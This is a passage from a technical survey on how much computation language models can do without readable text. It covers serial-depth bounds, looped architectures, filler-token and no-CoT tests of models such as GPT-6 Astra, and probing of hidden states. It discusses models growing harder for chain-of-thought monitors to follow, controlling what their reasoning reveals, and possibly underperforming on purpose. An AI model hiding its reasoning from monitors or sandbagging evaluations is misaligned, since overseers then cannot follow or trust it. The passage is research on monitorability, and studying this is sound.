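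One study compared the states before the model's output with those at progressively later positions. On a task based on an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on nearby ones, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. On a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the rest of the route, the states before the output also shared information with positions further ahead. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made them slightly less short-sighted. The states also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write, which can't be detected by monitoring only the output.

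These results don't give the number of bits carried per position, because compression discards an unknown amount and the size of the code list caps the estimate. A list of 1,024 codes, for example, can show at most 10 bits. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment and compare only the trends. They argue that their method has an advantage over probes, which may learn to compute the target themselves. But their autoencoder is also a trained network, and it may discard details that are small in the hidden states but important to the model. The method also doesn't separate the two channels. The early text helps determine both the early and the later states, so they would share information even if the model passed information on only through its text.

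### Opaque serial depth

These figures all count bits, but a channel with a very large capacity could still support very little reasoning. The other approach is to put an upper bound on the number of sequential computation steps a model can perform without emitting text. In a standard transformer, a hidden path can't return to a lower layer, so the number of layers is an obvious measure, but it is vague because people disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more than a simple multiplication.

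Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a more exact measure from complexity theory, circuit depth. They break the whole computation into gates, which are simple operations, such as addition, with at most two inputs. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can run in parallel don't add to it. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but a depth of only 12, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

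Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3.

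The opaque serial depth of a language model is the length of the longest path through its computation that doesn't pass through a step people can read, such as a sampled token. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. Nobody can find that circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because a table of every possible input and output would be enormous but have very little depth.

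For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The bound depends on text length because attention sums over all earlier positions, and the depth of those sums grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

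Sheffield and colleagues propose a version called NLS depth. (The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.) It allows a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, so its figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma above. For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and a text of S tokens, it is approximately

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Llama 3.1 8B with a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. With a single token it would be 2,080. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

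### Which steps count as readable

The result depends on which steps one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgement but suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step, and whether training pushed the step towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues turn the second test into a rule. Tokens count as readable if pre-training on human text gave them their meaning, the developer hasn't added symbols or vectors that lack such a meaning, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.

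This rule lets a developer calculate NLS depth before training. The drawback is that ordinary training never changes it, even if the model's written reasoning turns into gibberish. A single pass also has the same depth as a team of agents that exchange messages in text, however long they work. NLS depth limits unwritten sequential computation, but doesn't establish that anyone can follow the written part.

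Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their measure, because it comes from operations that take many sequential steps but very little computation. They take the high figure for Kimi-K3, another recent model, more seriously because some of its layers update a running state from one token to the next. However, a somewhat deeper circuit can do the same work in parallel, so the required depth doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the text.

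### Continuous latent reasoning

Some designs remove the limit by feeding hidden states back into the bottom layer. In Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, the model's final hidden state replaces the token embedding as the input at the next position. After 1,000 such steps, the opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

A model doesn't necessarily use this extra depth. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, in versions of GPT-2 that took six latent steps before answering. On logic problems, the models often gave the same answer without the six latent steps. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got 33% right, compared with 42% for a model that reasoned in text and 17% for one that answered immediately. When the models needed the latent steps and answered correctly, the researchers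 could recover the expected reasoning from the hidden states in 71–93% of cases, compared with 24–36% for wrong answers. These models were very small and the problems were easy, so a larger model with more training might make better use of the extra depth.

### Recurrent depth and shared cache slots

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If it repeats the entire pass k times, its opaque serial depth is k times as large. That factor stays fixed as the text grows if each repetition has its own place in the cache.

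Sheffield and colleagues note that Geiping and colleagues' 2025 paper on looped transformers also proposes sharing the cache between repetitions, which saves memory. For example, a model might run a block of layers four times at each position but have only two cache slots for it, with runs 1 and 3 using slot A and runs 2 and 4 using slot B.

1. At the first position, run 1 stores its keys and values in slot A. Run 3 later overwrites them with its own, which already reflect the results of runs 1 and 2.
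2. The model emits a token and moves to the second position. Run 1 there looks in slot A for the first position's keys and values, and gets those from run 3.
3. The second position therefore starts from late results of the first. By the time its own run 3 writes to slot A, it has added two more runs' worth of computation.
4. Run 1 at the third position reads these results, and the process repeats.

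Each new position makes the longest hidden path about two runs longer, so 1,000 tokens allow about 2,000 runs in sequence. With separate slots, run 1 could read only what run 1 had stored at earlier positions, and the path would never exceed four runs. The model still has to emit tokens to get new positions, but those tokens could all be dots.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
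| Standard transformer | In proportion to the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Looped transformer with separate cache slots | Multiplied by the number of repetitions |
| Looped transformer with shared cache slots | In proportion to the number of tokens |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Multiplied by the number of latent steps |
| Unreadable memory that persists between tasks | No limit from the architecture alone, since each task can build on the last |

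### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and press reports said it used recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This publicly commits OpenAI to a figure that rules out a model reasoning through hundreds of repetitions per token. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still treated the looping itself as only reported.

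Even doubling depth by looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary scaling, because depth has grown so slowly in open-weight models. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They think the extra depth may have made Astra's reasoning harder for monitors to follow, while OpenAI attributes this mainly to greater capability.

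Pachocki also didn't say how Astra's cache works or whether the figure covers a single token or a whole response. For a looped model with separate cache slots, the per-token and whole-response figures would be nearly the same. With shared slots, a model could stay within twice GPT-4's depth for each token but far exceed it over a long response. There is no public evidence that Astra shares slots, but outsiders can't rule it out without details of the architecture. They can still test how well a model solves problems when it can't write down its reasoning.

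## Testing what a model can do without useful text

The easiest test for hidden computation requires only graded questions and a way to prompt the model. A researcher stops the model from writing its reasoning, or replaces that reasoning with meaningless tokens, and counts how many questions the model still gets right. This works even on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose hidden states outsiders can't see.

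### The procedure

1. Suppress the written reasoning. In Greenblatt (2025), *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the prompt told models to reply with a number and nothing else, and ten worked examples showed them how. Where the developer allowed it, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so the next token had to belong to the answer.
2. Check that none leaks. Reasoning models can write a chain of thought that users never see, so the researcher needs a count of hidden reasoning tokens. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a study by outside researchers, the count was zero for all 71,000 samples in the filler experiments.
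3. Add filler tokens between the question and the answer, and vary their length and type. Greenblatt mostly used counting ("1 2 3 …") up to limits between 30 and 3,000, but also tried rows of dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum".
4. Compare results on the same questions with and without filler.

The last step, the paired test, makes the comparison much more sensitive because a model gets mostly the same questions right with or without filler. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45.2% of 907 competition problems correctly without filler and 51.0% with it. If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. Under Greenblatt's paired test, the probability is about one in 2.4 million, which implies that filler changed the outcome on only about one question in eight.

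Adding filler also changes the prompt, which can raise accuracy by itself. To test this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but supplied none, and accuracy was 45.8%, close to the baseline. With filler but no explanation of it, accuracy was 50.4%, so the tokens themselves made the difference.

Memorised answers are harder to rule out. On several well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without any reasoning, and its accuracy did not depend on problem difficulty. Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training, and put together a new set from easier or more obscure competitions. Accuracy on these problems fell as difficulty rose.

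### What a gain from filler measures

A model's accuracy without filler doesn't show that it spreads its work over several positions. Apart from reading the question, the model may do everything in one pass at the position where it answers, as DeepSeek V3 did with short chains of equations.

A gain from added dots is better evidence because dots have no task content. Once the researcher has ruled out an effect of the prompt's wording, the most likely explanation is that the model computes something at the dots' positions and later reads the result through keys and values. The dots have to come after the question because a position can't draw on later ones.

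Repeating the question also adds positions. Greenblatt found that this helped the strongest models about as much as filler did, and often helped weaker models more. But repetition may also help the model read the question better, because words in the second copy can draw on everything in the first. In the Mozart question, the second "Mozart" can draw on the 93 that comes after the first "Mozart". Filler is therefore the cleaner test of extra positions.

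Extra positions let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest hidden path by much. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes this limit using the complexity class TC⁰, which is roughly the set of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their width can grow with the input's length. A standard transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Adding filler doesn't change that, even if the amount of filler grows as a power of the input's length. Written reasoning can let the model solve problems outside the class, because each sampled token goes back in at the bottom layer.

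No-CoT accuracy is a lower bound on how much hidden work a model can do. Another prompt might raise accuracy, and a model trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately. It could also underperform on purpose. Memorisation inflates accuracy, so the bound is only as reliable as the checks for memorised answers.

The result also doesn't measure how many bits the model carries between positions. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, but the model may need dozens of intermediate results to reach it. And a model that does no better with dots may still pass a lot of information between positions that hold ordinary words.

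### Filler tokens from 2023 to 2025

The early results were negative. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps because of its content or because it gives the model more positions to compute at. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with "..." tokens on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the amount from none to the length of the longest chain of thought in 100 attempts at the question.

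Accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark. On some it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had seen little text of this kind in training. Real reasoning had raised accuracy on seven of the eight benchmarks, including a gain of 15 percentage points on algebra problems. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau and colleagues then showed that the architecture doesn't prevent models from using filler. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of number pairs, such as (0, 5), (7, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and has to decide whether any three pairs add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the last three pairs do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

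Dots make a parallel solution possible:

1. At each dot, one layer adds two of the pairs, for example (7, 5) + (2, 2) = (9, 7).
2. The next layer at that dot looks for a third pair that completes the sum, here (1, 3).
3. At the answer position, the model checks whether any of the dots found a match.

The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed on the harder versions without them, even after five times as many training steps. A list of 12 pairs has 66 possible sums of two pairs to check, and the answer is one bit.

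But the model needed special training to learn to use the dots. The training data had to include examples with all the intermediate sums written out in a fixed order, which the model could then learn to compute in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on the previous result were not enough. People's written reasoning usually has steps that depend on each other in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

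In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that many recent models benefit without special training. The table gives their accuracy on the competition problems.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 300 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | +2.2 |
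| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | −0.8 |

The two small declines could easily be noise, and the gains for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2 are barely statistically significant. The type of filler hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum. Brauer and colleagues later studied filler in DeepSeek V3 in much more detail.

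The amount of filler mattered more. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% without filler to 56.5% with a count to 30 and 58.7% with a count to 100, then fell to 55.5% with a count to 1,000. Filler can also lower accuracy. On the same kind of problem, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% without filler, 31.8% with a count to 100, and 68.3% with the problem repeated ten times. A researcher who had tried only counting could have concluded that this model can't use extra positions for arithmetic.

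Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the oldest model with a measurable gain, though Greenblatt tested it only with repeated questions. The ability therefore existed for well over a year before anyone documented it. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so it is unclear whether filler helps with anything else.

### No-CoT time horizons

Accuracy depends on which questions a researcher chooses, which makes it hard to track progress over several years. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) therefore expressed hidden ability in human working time in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% no-CoT time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning.

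They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, puzzles and tool use. For each model they fitted a logistic curve to its success on tasks of different lengths. One can write the curve as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, though the data are consistent with anything from 167 to 691 days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the gap exists because most progress since GPT-4 has come from reasoning in text.

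As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. Without useful text, GPT-5.5 can solve questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and this figure doubles every 437 days. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured what models could do invisibly, and that they don't claim current models hide their reasoning.

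A time horizon combines all the hidden work a model does, whether at one position or many, so it doesn't measure how much information passes between positions. Some of the benchmarks also require long answers or several turns, where the model's own output may help it.

### Estimates for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the outside researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of these benchmarks. It got at least 98% right on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so too few hard questions remained to fit a curve properly. The fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, but the slope s was only 0.276. With a curve that flat, the model's 80% horizon would be one minute, and small changes in the data can move the 50% horizon by hours.

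To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimated horizon to 19 minutes. Overall, they put the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Even the low end exceeds the 7 minutes that Ward and colleagues had projected for 2028.

A commenter asked what evidence supported the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra does poorly even on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku (31%) and a similar number puzzle called KenKen (15%). These scores make it plausible that Astra would fail some very long tasks, but do not show that it would fail all of them. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate is 1.1 hours and the upper limit is 219 hours, so the top of the published range depends mostly on the assumption.

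The raw scores are more informative. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Astra scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 1%. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Some of the improvement may come from a new system prompt that told Astra to give its answer as the first token, but this is unlikely to explain differences this large.

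Astra also gained more from filler than Opus 4.5 had. Counting to 500 raised its accuracy on the competition problems by 12.4 points (confidence interval 10.0 to 14.6), removing more than half of its errors. Counting to 10 added only 2.1 points. Of all the Astra results, this gain from filler is the most direct evidence that the model spreads useful work over several positions. But filler added at most a few points on graduate-level science questions, and it lowered accuracy on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

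The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had put Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone, according to the outside researchers. In December 2026 it published a broader study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. The study's main no-CoT result, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), was that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model AISI had tested before had got beyond about 6 minutes.

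### The weakness of estimated human times

Both of AISI's times are estimates, a weakness shared by much of this research. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Measured times are especially scarce for long tasks. METR (2026) had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

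If every estimate of human time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be correct. The trend would also be wrong if the error grew with task length. Ward and colleagues found roughly the same trend when they used only questions with measured human times, which makes the growth rate more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

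Human time is also an imperfect measure of the work a transformer does. Among the benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. A person has to read such a record from start to finish, while a transformer can process all of it in parallel. A half-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can carry out any half-hour train of thought in its hidden states.

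### What raises no-CoT ability

OpenAI's November 2026 study linked no-CoT ability to better text prediction and some architecture changes. It also covered reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The study measured text prediction by the perplexity of the base model, before any later training. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8, for example, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

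Pretraining also shapes the keys and values that later positions read. As a model gets better at predicting text, its internal results should therefore become more useful when it has to answer immediately. If so, developers can't easily avoid this improvement, because it comes from the same training that makes their models more capable.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, which is how well a model can control the content of its chain of thought. AISI tested this by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did so more reliably than older ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI calls both controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models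 become more intelligent.

### Tests of private state

In all these tests, the question determines the answer. Researchers can also test whether a model can choose something itself, without writing it down, and stay consistent with that choice later.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to pick a whole number from 1 to 10, keep it secret and reply only "Ready". The researcher then makes ten copies of the conversation and asks in the first whether the number is 1, in the second whether it is 2, and so on. A model that has settled on 7 should answer yes in one copy and no in the other nine. If the researcher can see the probability of "yes" in each copy, the ten values should add up to 1. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 in every copy has a total of 3, so it can't be answering from a single choice. The researcher has to suppress written reasoning here too, or the model could write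 the number in its chain of thought.

A failure is weak evidence that nothing is stored. The model may store a number in its hidden states but be unable to use it to answer this form of question, or it may have learned to answer no to guesses in general.

A success is also ambiguous, because the model may favour 7 whenever it is asked for a number from 1 to 10, and recompute that choice from the prompt each time. Its answers would then be consistent even if it had stored nothing at "Ready". Changing the prompt so that the model picks different numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the text still determines the choice (apart from rounding) and the model could still recompute it.

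Transplanting keys and values between runs can show whether a model stored a choice or recomputes it. Suppose the model picks 7 in one run and 4 in another, and we replace the first run's keys and values at "Ready" with the second's. If the model now answers yes when asked whether its number is 4, it is using what it stored there.

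## Reading hidden states with probes

If a model has chosen the number 7 but written only "Ready", a researcher with access to its hidden states can look for the 7 there, usually with a probe, without asking the model anything. Probes are easy to train, but their results are hard to interpret because a high score can come from information in the text or from something the probe itself learned.

### Setting up a probe

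The probe's target has to be something the text hasn't stated by the position the probe reads. It might be a token several positions ahead, the final answer of a chain of thought, or an intermediate value such as Mozart's age at death.

When a probe predicts something the model has not yet written, the labels need care because sampling from the same partial text can lead to different answers. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for comparing ways to analyse chains of thought, and labelled many of their test cases by resampling. For the task of predicting whether Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning, they generated 50 continuations from each point in the text and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed.

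The researcher then chooses which layers and positions to probe. Most studies probe the residual stream. Information found only in the top layer's output can't reach later positions except through the sampled token, so a study of the hidden-state channel should probe lower layers, or the keys and values.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, tried the second option. Averaged keys and values from Llama 3.1 8B made a poor general summary of a text. On one test that sorted texts by topic, they scored 0.59, compared with 0.95 for a model built for such tasks. Cached keys and values worked better for telling a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. On competition mathematics, a score based on how Qwen2-7B's cached vectors changed from token to token had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a similar score based on the residual stream, though for Llama the residual stream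 did better. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The simplest trained probes are linear. They multiply the hidden state h by a matrix W, add a vector b and apply softmax to get a probability for each possible answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses an even simpler version to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer before the model has written any reasoning. It averages the hidden states at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" separately for questions the model ends up answering yes and those it ends up answering no, then scores new states by how closely their direction matches the difference between the two averages.

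The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer instead of the top one, which gives roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This can work because every layer adds to the same running vector, but it misses information that the middle layers store in a different form. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put a small network between the hidden state and the unembedding and trained it to predict a token several places ahead, or the final answer.

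Finally, the researcher trains the probe on some questions and tests it on others. If the data were split only by token, strongly correlated states from the same chain of thought could appear in both sets, and the probe could score well using memorised answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four.

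### Conditional probing

We then need to compare the probe's score with that of a reader that sees only the text. Conditional probing, developed by Hewitt and colleagues, is a procedure for measuring quantity (b), the usable information that hidden states add to the text. Let B be a vector that represents the text and H the hidden state.

1. Join the two vectors and train a probe on [B; H].
2. Replace the hidden state with zeros and train a second probe of the same kind on [B; 0].
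3. Test both on new examples, and record each probe's loss (its average prediction error in bits).
4. Subtract the first probe's loss from the second's.

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, and any other constant would work. With too little training data, the extra inputs can make the first probe worse, which makes the estimate too low.

Using this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information derived from context lasts into the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and that only the information available from the word itself fades. Ordinary comparisons had commonly suggested that part-of-speech information in general fades in the later layers.

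In that study, B was the word's embedding. For a chain of thought, B has to represent the whole text, and there is no neutral way to do that. B could be a list of word counts, a summary vector from another model, or the probabilities that a capable monitor assigns to each possible answer after reading the text.

### How strong the text baseline must be

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared four influential probing studies with simple classifiers that had only surface features of the input, to find out how much a missing or weak text baseline can inflate a result. In one of the studies, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with a reported accuracy of 94–98%. A classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probe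 scores can't show whether the model represents them.

Another of the four had found that hidden states reveal whether a statement is true. The text classifier was 97–99% accurate on statements that compare two numbers, so testing probes on them showed little. But when Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance, while the published probes still reached 97%. Training and testing on different subject matter is a good way to remove shortcuts that depend on wording.

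A strong language model isn't always a strong baseline. Ivanova and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read Qwen's reasoning and predict whether it would stop within 100 tokens. When they tuned the GPT-5.2 monitors on other subject matter, the monitors predicted a stop in at least 93% of cases, although the correct figure was 50%. Probes reached an AUROC above 0.90, but a classifier based on weighted word counts also did far better than GPT-5.2. Much of the signal was therefore in the text, not only in the hidden states, and GPT-5.2 had missed it.

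Part of the reason may be that the word-count classifier and the probes learned from labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 got a task description and at most a few examples. A fair comparison would give the text readers the same training data as the probe and use the best text reader as the baseline.

The text readers also need to see the same text as the model. If a researcher hides the beginning of a chain of thought from a text reader, a probe on later states has an unfair advantage, because those states contain a lot of information about the hidden tokens. Length can also be a shortcut, because a chain of thought that is already long is more likely to be near its end. Ivanova and colleagues therefore balanced their test set to include equally many positive and negative cases at each length.

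### Checking what the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe can memorise labels or learn to solve the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019 to check for this. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a high score means that the probe has memorised them. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control.

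This check works because the same words occur in both the training and the test data. If every test question is new, no probe can predict its random label better than chance, so a higher score usually means that information has leaked between the two sets.

Voita and Titov's 2020 method accounts for the probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each with 16 equally likely values. Sending them directly takes 4,000 bits. A probe that takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of uncertainty per label lowers the total to 1,500. A probe that memorises the labels would itself take about 4,000 bits to describe, so it saves nothing. Hewitt and colleagues note that, unlike usable information, this method also reflects how easily a probe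 can learn the task from examples.

A researcher can also choose a target that the probe can't compute itself. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave a small transformer random numbers x and looked for sin(10x) in its hidden states. Because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship to x, a linear probe could find the sine only if the transformer had computed it.

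A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested its probe by adding an artificial answer signal to the hidden states, and the probe still detected the signal at a tenth of full strength. This makes a low score from that probe stronger evidence of absence, although the model's own signal may take a different form from the artificial one.

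The result can also depend on the kind of probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from partway through a long chain of thought. Linear probes on single positions did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position, succeeded on the same models.

### Floors and ceilings

Even a clean probe score is hard to judge without knowing what scores were possible. Garg places each score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that any reader could do with the full input. The normalised score is

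(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, as a medical meta-analysis does. The input included each study's result and sampling error, but not how much the true effect varied between studies, which the model had to infer from the results. The target was a measure of the studies' combined precision, which depends on both the sampling error and the variation between studies. Garg scored predictions by R², the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for.

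The sampling errors alone gave a floor of 0.01, and the full input gave a ceiling of 0.82. The probe scored 0.64, so its normalised score was

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78.

Garg then switched to data in which sampling error dominated. The probe's score fell to 0.40, and the model's own predictions became 12 to 15 times less accurate. It seemed that the hidden states had become less informative. But the floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling only 0.47, which gives

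(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The hidden states held about the same share of the available information as before, but the data contained less information. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain from adding hidden states roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

Normalised scores can also be negative. One of the four published studies probed a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was 74% accurate. A text baseline that gave each disc the colour of the player who placed it, ignoring the rule that discs change colour, was 80% accurate, so the normalised score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The network did represent the board, but in terms of the current player and the opponent. When later researchers labelled the squares that way, a linear probe reached 99%, far above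 a floor of 81%.

A probe reading a language model's hidden states can be no more accurate than the best possible prediction from the full text, because the text determines the states (apart from rounding). This ceiling is 100% for Mozart's age plus 93, but lower for an answer the model has yet to sample. If 30 of 50 continuations end in the most common answer, the best possible guess at that point is right about 60% of the time, so a probe that is right 55% of the time is close to the ceiling. Underestimating the ceiling makes the normalised score too high.

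### What hidden states reveal about later tokens

In ordinary text, probes can't predict tokens very far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict tokens up to eight places ahead in three models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes were no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was.

Xu, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in chains of thought. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks, expecting it to plan better than a general-purpose model. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell after that. The probes could predict tokens further ahead on tasks with repetitive reasoning, such as counting digits one by one.

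But repetitive text is predictable without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later tokens, but so could anyone who reads the text.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Information useful for later tokens could get into the hidden states in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

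A probe can't distinguish the two, so Wu and colleagues changed the training. Normally, an error at position 10 adjusts what the model computes at position 10 and at all earlier positions. In their "myopic" training, it adjusts only the computation at position 10. The model can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer rewards it for making them useful to later positions. They call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

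They first tried this on a task designed to require pre-caching. The model received a random number x at each position. Sometimes it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, and otherwise it repeated the current x. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one in advance. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's normalised loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given 1.26. The ordinary model learned to prepare the sines even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time.

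Natural language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on web text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Focused on the next token, with earlier states supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

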